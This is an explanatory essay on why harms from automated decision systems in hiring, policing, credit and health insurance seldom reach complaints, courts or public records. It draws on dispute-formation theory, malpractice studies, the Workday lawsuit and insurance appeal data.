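# Why harms from automated decision systems rarely lead to complaints or lawsuits

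## From injury to complaint, lawsuit and public record

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or strongly shapes a decision that an official or manager signs. Some systems apply fixed rules written by a programmer, while others use machine learning to derive rules from past data. Public agencies use them to award benefits, screen visa applications and set exam grades. Companies use them to rank job applicants or to decide which treatments an insurer will pay for. The agency or company that uses a system is its operator, and whoever built it is the developer. An affected person is anyone the system makes a decision about, including people who never use the software and don't know it exists.

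Outsiders usually learn about harm from automated decision systems through complaints, lawsuits and press reports, which are a poor guide to how much harm occurs. An injury has to pass through several stages before outsiders can see it, and most injuries seem to never get past the early ones. Sociologists described this pattern more than forty years ago, and medical researchers have since measured parts of it for harm done by doctors and drugs.

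### Harm, error and complaint come apart

An *error* is a decision that the facts or the operator's own rules do not support. *Harm* is a person's loss of money, time, health, liberty or opportunity. A *complaint* is any statement to the operator, the developer or a regulator that something went wrong. An *appeal* is a formal request that the operator or an independent body reconsider one decision. A *lawsuit* is a claim before a court. An *incident report* is an entry in a public collection such as the AI Incident Database. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that database counts any alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system as an incident.

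Suppose a letting agent uses software to score applicants for flats, and the software mistakenly links one applicant, Joan, to the eviction of another woman with the same name. The agent turns Joan down, and she spends two months in a hostel. The error has harmed her, but if she assumes that someone with a better salary got the flat, no complaint or lawsuit follows.

Small changes to the story show how the terms differ. If the agent ignores the score and rents Joan the flat, there is an error but no harm. If the eviction really is hers, and the agent rejects everyone evicted in the past ten years, she ends up in the hostel without any error, though the policy may still be unfair. She may well complain in that case too, so a complaint does not establish an error. She may appeal without complaining, because the rejection letter had a box to tick for a second look. A tenants' association may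 sue over the software before any applicant complains. A journalist may submit invented applicants, discover the confusion of names and publish the result, and a database editor may then record a near-harm in which nobody was injured. Joan may also sue and agree to keep quiet as part of a settlement, so that her case never appears in a database.

Computer scientists also use the term *recourse* for when a person changes the outcome by changing something about herself, such as saving a larger deposit. Recourse in this sense assumes the decision was correct, as Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) point out in *Conceptualising Contestability*, whereas an appeal allows that it may have been wrong.

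### Naming, blaming, claiming

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) gives the standard account of how injuries become legal disputes. It starts with an injury that the injured person has not recognised. *Naming* is recognising that the experience harmed her. The injury becomes a grievance through *blaming*, when she holds a person or organisation at fault and believes that something could be done about it. *Claiming* is taking the grievance to whoever she holds responsible and asking for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute when the other side rejects all or part of it, and delay can count as rejection.

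Their example is asbestosis. Shipyard workers who had installed insulation for ten years took trouble breathing for granted. The disease became a basis for compensation only when they saw their condition as a problem (naming) and held the employer or the manufacturer responsible (blaming).

Felstiner and colleagues held that most of the attrition happens at these early stages, before any institution has a record of the problem. Drawing on attribution theory from psychology, they argued that people who blame themselves for a bad experience are less likely to see it as an injury, and less likely to voice it if they do. They also conjectured that cheaper courts and free legal advice mainly help people who already have a dispute, and so may widen the inequality they are meant to reduce. The article offers a framework and cites a few surveys, but does not itself measure the attrition.

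Kritzer later applied the idea to litigation, describing lawsuits as the product of stages, barriers and transitions across the barriers. Six stages are useful for describing automated decisions. First, the affected person notices the harm. Second, she attributes it to the system rather than to bad luck, her own mistake or a clerk. Third, she complains. Fourth, she or someone acting for her proves what the system did. Fifth, her case joins others like it, perhaps in a group claim, which is one legal action on behalf of many people. Sixth, some public record of the case survives. The first two stages depend heavily on *notice*, which means being told that a decision was made, that a system was involved and how to challenge it.

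A public record can also lead to complaints, reversing the usual order. Felstiner and colleagues describe a woman in Chicago who won damages from the police for a strip search during a routine traffic stop. After she appeared on television, hundreds of women called the station with similar stories.

### Why so little reaches the record

The share of harms that reach the public record is a product of conditional shares, each counted only among the people who got through the stage before:

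share on record = (share who notice) × (share of those who blame the system) × (share of those who complain) × (share of complaints that reach a court) × (share of court cases that leave a public record)

Proof and the joining of cases both affect the fourth factor, since they largely decide whether a complaint is worth taking to court. The table starts with 10,000 harmed people and uses invented but plausible shares for each stage. The last column shows, for each stage, how many cases would be recorded if everyone got through it and the other shares stayed the same.

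| Stage | Share that gets through | Number left | Recorded cases if this stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | 40% | 4,000 | 5 |
| Blame the system | 50% | 2,000 | 4 |
| Complain | 5% | 100 | 40 |
| Reach a court | 10% | 10 | 20 |
| Leave a public record | 20% | 2 | 10 |

Only two of the 10,000 cases reach the public record, although the share at each stage doesn't look implausible. Doubling any one share raises the total to four, and doubling all five raises it to 64. Even if a complaints procedure were so good that everyone who blamed the system used it, only 40 cases would reach the record, because the other four stages would still apply. Court reform also does nothing for the 8,000 people who never noticed the harm or never blamed the system for it, which is the basis for the suspicion about access to justice.

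Multiplying the shares simplifies the real process, because the shares affect each other. If an easier form brings in more complaints but the tribunal can hear no more cases than before, the next share falls. Publicity has the opposite effect, as in Chicago. The number of cases also differs from the number of people, since one group claim can represent thousands. Multiplying the shares is still the right first calculation, because it shows how a record with two entries is compatible with large-scale harm.

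### Base rates from medicine

Researchers have measured parts of this chain for harm done by people. In *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the medical records of a random sample of 31,429 patients hospitalised in New York State in 1984 with statewide malpractice claims. Reviewers found that negligent care had injured 280 of the patients. Eight of those 280 had filed a claim, a weighted rate of 1.53% (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.2%).

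The statewide totals overstate how often negligently injured patients filed claims. Negligent injuries outnumbered claims by 7.6 to 1, which would mean that about one in eight of these patients claimed, if every claim came from one of them. But most of the claims in the sample came from patients whose injuries, if they had any, did not meet the study's definition of negligence. A ratio of complaints to harms is of little use unless we know that the complaints are about those harms.

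*Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) repeated the New York study with 14,700 hospital records from 1992, because New York had been a litigious state in a litigious decade. Of the patients who had suffered negligent injury, 97% did not claim. The estimated chance that a negligent injury led to a claim was 2.5%, rising only to 3.8% where the disability was significant or major. A "claim" meant any demand for compensation, with or without a lawsuit, so the share reaching court can only have been lower. The estimates rest on only 18 claims that matched the sample, 4 of which involved negligence.

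The other 14 claims came from patients who had not been negligently injured, but malpractice claims are still evidence of negligence, even though nearly all negligent injuries go unclaimed. *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* compares the situation to screening for a rare disease, where most positive results are false even if the test is fairly good. A negligently injured patient is, on average, more than 20 times as likely to claim as a patient without such an injury. The Utah and Colorado figures give a similar ratio of about 26, with 4 claims among 161 negligent injuries and 14 among some 14,500 other patients.

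In Colorado, Studdert and colleagues found that injured patients who did not file a claim were more likely than those who did to be over 75, to be on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) or to have only a slight disability from the injury.

Reporting rates for suspected drug reactions are low, even though reporting one is not expensive or hostile in the way a malpractice claim is. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions (2006)* reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had found reactions through intensive data collection and then checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. The median share missing was 94%, with the middle half of the studies between 82% and 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%. Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites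 a Canadian study in which 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a severe skin reaction, reached the national programme. The same review cites an Australian hospital where 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. Reporting rates vary too much for anyone to calculate the number of harms by multiplying the number of reports by a standard factor.

Institutions, like individuals, can fail to recognize an event as harm, even when trained staff have the patient's chart. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), identified 299 harm events among 770 hospital patients. Hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events and had recorded 94 of them in their own systems. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94, but they had reported only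 5. They reported another 7 voluntarily. Staff had not considered the event to be harm in 46% of the missed cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

None of these rates transfers directly to automated decisions. An injured patient knows she was in hospital, there is a file on her treatment, and damages can be large enough to pay for a lawyer. A wrongly scored applicant may have none of these advantages, which suggests lower rates. But filing an appeal form costs far less than bringing a malpractice claim, and some operators enclose the form with the decision. If nothing else is known about a system, a reporting rate in the single digits of percent seems a sensible starting point, but it is only a guess.

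### Old barriers and new ones

Many of the things that stop people from challenging automated decisions also stop them from challenging decisions made by human officials. Lyons and colleagues list the obstacles that researchers had found when US states used algorithms to make decisions: no notice that a decision had been made, poor explanations, too little information about how to appeal, cost, time and ignorance of legal rights. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), which studied responses to recorded AI incidents, likewise found that lawsuits were slow, legally complex and easier for people and organisations with money.

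Automation changes how harm spreads. Malik, Viljanen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context* that algorithms may not change which harms arise, but that they build error into the system, spread it faster and further, and make it harder for people to see clearly. While a caseworker who misreads a rule harms her own clients, a wrong software setting can affect every applicant, as happened with MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud. Their argument rests on three notorious failures, so it shows how harm can spread this way but not how often it does.

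Scale and uniformity can also help harms come to light. At the rate in the invented example, a caseworker who harms 50 people has about a 1% chance of producing even one recorded case, while software that harms 10,000 would produce about two. Large failures are therefore more likely to surface, but they also leave far more people without a recorded case. Proving a uniform error once could settle thousands of cases, if the people affected find out that they share it. Invisibility has no such benefit, because Joan may never learn that a score existed, whereas a patient can at least name the surgeon.

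### Counting harms that nobody reported

Court records cannot show how often automated decision systems cause harm. Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, classed only 4.69% of 559 US federal court opinions involving AI as concerning discrimination or systemic bias, but they conclude that outcomes depend less on where AI has caused harm than on which harms existing statutes recognise. Incident databases give only a minimum for the number of harms, and their counts are also hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count mixes together people's readiness to report, the amount of *exposure* (how many people or decisions the harm could have touched) and the rate of harm per exposure.

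Researchers can learn more from reports if they know something about who reports. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence (2025)* sets out conditions on reporting behaviour under which individual reports support inferences about true rates of harm, and tests the method on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions. However, establishing those conditions usually requires an independent count.

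Reviewers in the medical studies sampled patients, decided from the records who had been injured, and only then looked for claims. An auditor can do the same with automated decisions by drawing a sample that includes uncontested decisions and checking each one against the file and the rules. A public inquiry can do it after a scandal, if it has the power to obtain the operator's records. Felstiner and colleagues had proposed something similar for house buyers, suggesting that a researcher could find unfair loan terms by reading the contracts. In each case, comparing the number of harms found with the number of complaints gives the reporting rate. The count still depends on how harm is defined, and the hospital staff and the inspector general's reviewers plainly used different definitions.

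Surveys reach people who never complained and whose files no auditor will open. They work best for harms that people noticed but did not pursue. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* warns that many injuries nobody perceived "simply have no hope of being recorded" by this method, however good the questionnaire. The questions can also change what they measure. For example, a shipyard worker may first think of himself as ill when a researcher asks about his breathing.

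## People often cannot tell that a system decided or that it erred

People can miss the harm for three reasons. They may not know that anyone made a decision about them. They may know about the decision but not that software made or shaped it. Or they may know both but not that the decision was wrong, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

People don't notice when an online advertising system decides not to show them an advert. A woman who never sees an advert for life insurance gets no rejection letter and has no reason to wonder why. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) analyses 15 US enforcement actions, several of them about adverts. One alleges that Facebook's algorithm discriminated against women in showing life insurance adverts, and another alleges that Meta targeted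 job adverts by gender and age. In June 2022 the Justice Department announced a settlement with Meta over housing adverts, with a penalty of $115,054. Meta also agreed to narrow the gap between the people eligible to see a housing advert and the people who actually see it, which Meta can measure but the people left out cannot.

Sometimes even the company does not know whom it affected. When Allstate settled a case in 2007 over insurance premiums that allegedly discriminated by race, it had no record of its policyholders' race. Chien and colleagues report that prospective members of the class action therefore could not be notified.

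Job applicants know that they applied, but often not who or what assessed them. Fortune (2021) describes an applicant named Anthony who recorded a video interview for a seasonal job at Target, using software from the company HireVue. Target said that its employees watched the recordings and that it did not use HireVue's algorithms to judge them. Anthony had no way to know this, and her rejection email offered no specific feedback, so she could easily have blamed an algorithm that, by Target's account, played no part.

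### Why one rejection is not evidence of a fault

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. The employer interviews 50 and rejects 950, including 30 whom its screening software wrongly removed because of a fault. Each rejected applicant has about a 3% chance of being one of the 30. Even an applicant who knew about the fault would be right to think that it probably hadn't affected her.

Her rejection also gives her no reason to suspect a fault. The employer has 50 interview places whether or not the software works, so it would reject 950 people either way, and a rejection is equally likely with or without a fault.

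Someone who can see all the applications is much better placed to notice a problem. Suppose 600 of the applicants are over forty, and the 30 people wrongly removed are the only ones over forty who should have had an interview. The employer then interviews 50 of the 400 younger applicants and none of the older ones. Chien and colleagues describe a US regulator's rule of thumb that treats a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's as a possible sign of discrimination. The older applicants' rate is zero, but each of them has received the same email as hundreds of younger applicants.

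A long run of rejections is more informative, though less than it seems. If each application has a 5% chance of leading to an interview and the outcomes are independent, someone who sends 100 applications has about a 0.6% chance of getting no interviews. With a 2% chance per application, that rises to about 13%. In practice the outcomes aren't independent, since the same CV goes to every employer. A hundred failures suggest a common cause, but it could be the software, the CV or the job market.

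### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, an IT worker in North Carolina, concluded that software was the common cause of his failed job applications. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Millions of Résumés Never Make It Past the Bots*, he applied for more than 100 jobs while unemployed between 2017 and 2019 and in the few years after, and each time he was rejected or heard nothing. Some rejections arrived in the middle of the night or within an hour of his application. He noticed that many of the employers used the same recruiting platform, made by Workday. Manasturean's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* reports that an email at 1:30 on a weekend morning was his "watershed moment". "It didn't make sense that my failure rate was 100%," he told the Journal, as quoted by the jobs site eFinancialCareers.

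Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. In February 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. He said the tools learned from biased data and that the personality tests some employers required would screen out people with his conditions. Workday denies the claims.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of his complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. According to the law firm Proskauer (2024), the court found that his rejections alone did not show a broad disparity, and that it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools is allegedly discriminatory". An outsider can hardly be expected to identify that use before a court has ordered anyone to hand over records.

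The amended complaint did better, partly because it gave times. Mobley had applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection email less than an hour later. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Lin held that such emails made it plausible that software had made the decision. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the claim of disparate impact, which means that a practice harms a protected group more than others, regardless of intent. She also held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it.

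Another of Mobley's rejections gave stronger evidence of an error. He was working for Hewlett Packard on contract when he applied there for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing. The company rejected him the next month. Few applicants can make such a close comparison, and even this one doesn't rule out that a better candidate applied.

The night-time emails are weaker evidence than they look. Workday told the Journal that employers can set "knockout questions" that trigger an automatic rejection, such as whether the applicant holds a required licence. A rejection within the hour may therefore come from a rule the employer wrote. The court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) excludes from the case people whom the software screened only on criteria the employer had chosen.

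That order, issued in May 2025, provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a group claim that people must choose to join. It was open to applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened, but not recommended, since September 2020. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, which employers can turn on or off, compares an application with the job posting and grades the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday acknowledged that it could see which customers had enabled AI features, and said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during that period.

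Applicants could not see which employers had used Workday's AI, so the court had to design a procedure to find out for them. Under the *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), people needed to know only that they had been over 40 when they applied through Workday. They listed the employers on an online form, and an independent administrator compared the names with Workday's list of customers that had used the AI. The lawyers would later get records from the employers to determine whether the AI had marked a particular person down. Joining had a drawback for anyone still looking for work, since the employers would learn their name. The plaintiffs had to pay for the notice and spread it through social media, and the order ruled out using Workday's own platform, where the applicants had accounts. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins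 Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb (2026).

More than 15,000 people have joined the collective action against Workday. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the collective, which would leave each member to sue alone. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday argues that there is "no evidence" that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them, that employers made the decisions, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. It also opposes a separate request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability, which it says would include millions of applicants. Judge Lin will hear both matters on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

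Workday argues that the plaintiffs' declarations describe applications to 112 employers that had turned on a disputed AI feature and nearly 500 that had not, and that both groups rejected the plaintiffs or didn't reply. If the figures are right, fewer than one in five of these employers had used the disputed AI, so applicants who see Workday's name on an application page can't reliably tell whether AI was involved. But the comparison is little evidence of whether the AI was biased. People who join a lawsuit over rejections have mostly been rejected by all sorts of employers, and they would have had the same experience if the AI had a fault like the one in the worked example.

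The figures in the case also do not provide a reporting rate. Dividing 15,000 by 1.1 billion would compare people with applications, and most of those applications may have come from younger people or gone to employers that never turned on the AI.

### Arrests after a face recognition match

Someone under arrest knows that the police made a decision about her, but she may not know that it began with facial recognition software. The software compares a face from an image, such as shop camera footage, with a database of photographs and returns possible matches.

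Robert Williams learned only by accident that a computer had wrongly identified him as a thief. Detroit police arrested him in front of his family in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. According to Kashmir Hill's *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (The New York Times, 2020), detectives showed Williams a still from the shop's camera. He held it beside his face to show that it was someone else, and one detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Without that remark, Williams could have believed that a witness had picked him out.

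By January 2025 The Washington Post had counted at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after a face recognition match. More cases have become public since. In August 2025 The New York Times reported that New York police had arrested Trevis Williams, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. The count is a minimum because it includes only cases in which someone discovered both the mistake and the use of the software.

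People often don't learn that a system was involved in a decision about them. For *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), The Washington Post examined police records from more than 1,000 investigations that had used the technology. Officers often left it out of their reports, writing that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means" or crediting a witness. In Miami, searches had led to at least 186 arrests over four years, but only about one in 16 of the people arrested had learned that police used the software. Most of them may well have been guilty, but a defendant who thinks a witness identified him will challenge the witness's memory and won't ask how many other faces the software returned.

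Customers are even less likely to discover that a shop has used face recognition on them. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used it to look for suspected shoplifters, and Chien and colleagues cite a finding by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that a single stored image produced over 900 alerts in five days. Anyone reading the log of alerts could tell that something was wrong, but a customer whom staff followed around the shop would not see the log and might just think the guard was unpleasant.

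### What the public knows

The Pew Research Center found in *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023) that 61% of US adults had heard nothing at all about employers using AI in hiring. The survey dates from December 2022, just as chatbots were becoming popular, so the share has probably fallen. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in the UK for *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025). About nine in ten had heard of face recognition in policing, but fewer than one in five knew that AI could help assess eligibility for welfare benefits.

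These surveys measure whether people have heard of a use of AI, not whether they know when someone has used it on them. Many of the people arrested in Miami had presumably heard of face recognition. General awareness may help a person suspect that a system was involved, as it seems to have helped Mobley, but it isn't enough to confirm the suspicion.

### Duties to tell people

The GDPR, the European data protection law, imposes the broadest duties. Articles 13 and 14 require an organisation that holds personal data to disclose automated decision-making and give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 lets a person ask for the same information. Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. When such a decision is allowed because of consent or a contract, the person has the right to have a human step in, to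 give her side and to contest the decision, as Lyons and colleagues explain.

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so they arguably don't cover a recruiter who reads a ranking and then picks from the top. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by holding that a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An organisation can also meet its Article 13 duty to tell people about automated decisions with a paragraph in a privacy policy, which they accept months before any decision and probably never read.

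In February 2025 the same court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles applied to her data. A complex formula was not enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims that the material contains trade secrets, a regulator or court must examine it and weigh the competing interests. The ruling helps people who ask for an explanation, but people who don't suspect that a decision was automated won't think to ask.

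The EU's AI Act goes further. Article 26(11) requires operators of listed high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and benefits, to tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them, so it covers a recruiter who uses a system's ranking. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Neither article requires operators to disclose how often their systems are wrong. A 2026 amendment postponed the duty to inform until 2 December 2027, and the right to an explanation presumably has little practical effect before then because it depends on the same high-risk list.

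The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened restrictions on automated decisions. It lets organisations make significant decisions by wholly automated means in most cases, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. Organisations must still give people information about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and get a human to step in. These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved, which the affected person is badly placed to judge.

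New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, shows how a duty to inform can fail. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must publish a yearly bias audit and tell candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, which means about 3% of the employers had posted a notice.

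The 97% without a notice did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer without a notice may use no such tool, consider its tool exempt, or be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues chose their title because an outsider cannot tell which.

New York City passed a law because job applicants could not see the software employers used, but the department responsible for enforcing it relied mainly on applicants' complaints to find employers that kept the software hidden. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the department had received two complaints in two years. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

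### Whether notice helps people who cannot act on it

Critics of notice can reply that knowing about a system does little for people who have no practical way to challenge it. The Houston school district used a statistical score to judge teachers and in some cases to end their contracts. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) recounts that the teachers knew about the score but could not check it because its developer kept the method secret. Twelve teachers and their union had to sue to establish that this violated the teachers' right to due process.

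Even people who know they can appeal often don't. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, most of whom used platforms that let them appeal the removal of a post. 230 had appealed and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who didn't appeal said they did not know how or did not expect a reply. The users were not a random sample, and a deleted post matters less than a lost job, but both reasons would also apply to a rejected applicant.

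An error that shows up only across a group is also hard to detect from an explanation of one decision. In the worked example, an older applicant might learn that the software had graded her match with the job as "low". That explanation would be accurate, but she still wouldn't know that the software had given the same grade to all the other qualified applicants over forty. Lyons and colleagues make a similar point about Australian administrative law, where appeals deal with individual decisions but an ombudsman can investigate problems that no single case would reveal.

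Explanations can, however, clear a system of blame. New York's financial regulator investigated the Apple Card after customers complained that it discriminated against women. For each complainant, the bank could identify the factors behind its decision, such as income or missed payments, and Chien and colleagues report that the regulator found no unlawful discrimination. Some customers might never have complained if they had received those reasons at the start. Better notice could therefore lead to fewer but more accurate complaints.

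The strongest evidence that notice matters comes from Mobley's case. Four people had joined him when he asked the court to let him notify others, and more than 15,000 have joined since. Press coverage must account for some of them. Unlike a sentence in a privacy policy, the notice also came with a form to fill in, an administrator to check which employers had used the AI, and lawyers already running the case.

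## Why contesting a decision seldom pays: the evidence from health insurance

Someone who knows about a decision and thinks it is wrong may still be sensible to leave it alone, because contesting it takes effort and may fail. In the simplest model, a person contests a decision when

chance of success × sum at stake > cost in money, time and strain

Suppose an insurer refuses to pay a $400 bill for a scan. The patient, Maria, would need about ten hours to read her policy, get a letter from her doctor, wait on the phone and write an appeal. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy research organisation KFF, reports that 34% of appeals to insurers succeeded on HealthCare.gov, the federal website where people without insurance from an employer or a public programme can buy it. At that rate, an appeal would bring Maria $136 on average. If she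 values her time at $20 an hour, her ten hours are worth $200, so she would lose an average of $64 by appealing.

With those figures, an appeal is worth the time only if the bill is above about $590. For a $400 bill, Maria would need either a better-than-even chance of winning or a procedure that takes less than seven hours. Her decision also depends on what she thinks her chance is. If she guesses 10%, the appeal looks worth $40, or two hours of her time. Even 34% may be too optimistic for her, since people who chose to appeal probably had better cases than those who didn't.

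Insurers also have little financial reason to fix a faulty rule, because so few patients appeal. Suppose a rule wrongly denies 1,000 claims of $400 each, and 0.3% of the patients appeal, which is about the rate on HealthCare.gov. Even if all three win, the insurer pays only $1,200 of the $400,000 it owes. Appeals at this rate put almost no pressure on insurers, though regulators or bad publicity may. This doesn't show that insurers deny claims on purpose.

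### Effort, ignorance and delay

In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the burdens of dealing with a bureaucracy into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what one is entitled to and how to claim it. Compliance costs are the forms, records, fees and deadlines. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the feeling of being at someone else's mercy. All three are higher for people who are ill, as people with denied medical claims often are. Someone who has just had a stroke, for example, may be unable to do ten hours of paperwork that a healthy person would find a nuisance.

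Learning costs come first, because Maria can't consider an option she has never heard of. A patient who loses an appeal to the insurer can often file an external appeal, which asks an independent reviewer to look at the case. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, while 51% were unsure and 9% thought they had no such right. Among people with marketplace plans, such as those sold on HealthCare.gov, 34% believed they had this right.

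Delay reduces the benefit of a successful appeal. Darlene Buckner, a plaintiff in a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, had open-heart surgery in November 2023, and her doctor wanted her to recover in a rehabilitation centre or nursing facility. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the insurer refused to approve this and she went home. A hospital case worker appealed for her on 16 November and won the next day. But the hospital had already discharged her, so she needed a new referral, and she went without treatment for several days before the nursing facility admitted her on 21 November. Eight days later she was back in hospital. She blames the gap in her care, but nobody has yet proved that it was the cause.

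Software may also lower the cost of appealing. KFF notes that companies are developing AI tools to help patients and doctors contest denials. If such a tool cut Maria's ten hours to two, her appeal would cost $40 and would be worthwhile for bills above about $118, so appeal rates may rise. The tool would do less to reduce delay, and it would not help patients who never think of appealing.

### How many denials people appeal

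In 2024, insurers on HealthCare.gov denied about 85 million in-network claims, or 19% of those they received. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, about 0.3%, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials that were appealed. Patients also filed at least 5,881 external appeals, roughly one for every 14,500 denials. Both appeal counts are minimums because the government withholds any insurer's figure below ten.

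Insurers disclose these figures because the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, requires them to. The requirement also covers employers' plans, which insure most Americans under 65, but so far the federal government has applied it only to plans on HealthCare.gov. The published data cover bills for care that patients have received, but leave out refusals to approve treatment in advance.

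Patients with a real grievance probably appeal more often than 0.3% of the time, because many denials harm nobody. About a quarter of the reasons insurers gave for denials were administrative, such as duplicate claims, missing information and late filing. Only 5% concerned medical necessity, meaning the insurer thought the patient didn't need the treatment. Another 36% fell under "other". An insurer does nothing wrong by refusing to pay the same bill twice. And if a clinic corrects a form and files a new claim, the first claim can still count as denied after the insurer has paid the second.

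If 5% of the 85 million denials concerned medical necessity and every appeal came from that group, patients would have appealed about 6% of those denials. The true figure must be lower, since some appeals concern other things and insurers can list several reasons for one claim. Appeals were also uncommon in KFF's 2023 survey, where one in ten insured adults who reported a problem with their insurance had filed a formal appeal. The survey counted people who knew they had a problem, while the federal data count claims, including many that the patient may never have looked at.

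People appeal more often when they have more to lose. Medicare Advantage plans are privately run versions of Medicare, the public insurance for Americans over 65 and some younger disabled people. The plans often require prior authorization, which means the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient gets it. In 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refusals, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. That is about forty times the rate on HealthCare.gov. The model predicts a difference in this direction, since a refusal in advance can stop the treatment itself. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of higher stakes, because prior authorization also involves the doctor from the start, and a doctor's office that appeals every week has much less to learn about the process than a patient who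 appeals once.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

If insurers reverse 34% of the denials that patients appeal, it is tempting to conclude that a third of all denials are wrong. But the appealed denials are a tiny and unusual sample. The total number of wrong denials is

(appealed denials × share of them that were wrong) + (unappealed denials × share of them that were wrong)

If every reversed denial was wrong and every upheld denial was right, about 89,000 appealed denials were wrong. Nobody has measured how often unappealed denials are wrong. If they were wrong a tenth as often as appealed ones, or 3.4% of the time, about 2.9 million of them would be wrong. The table shows the total number of wrong denials under other assumptions.

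| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Total wrong denials |
|---|---|
| None | 0.09 million |
| 0.34% (a hundredth of the rate on appeal) | 0.4 million |
| 3.4% (a tenth) | 3.0 million |
| 34% (the same rate) | 28.9 million |

The largest total is more than 300 times the smallest, and all four fit the published data equally well. Each percentage point of error among the unappealed denials adds about 850,000 wrong decisions, more than three times the number of appeals. An error rate below 1%, near the top of the table, is plausible if patients with good cases usually appeal. But the rate could exceed 34% if the sickest patients have the best cases and the least energy to pursue them. Narrowing the range would require checking a sample of the unappealed denials, since more precise data on appeals would not help.

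Reversal rates are also an unreliable measure of how many denials were wrong. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that a reversal may mean only that the doctor left out a document the first time. An insurer may also be wrong when it upholds its own denial. In a study KFF cites of external appeals over cancer genetic tests, independent reviewers overturned 30% of the denials.

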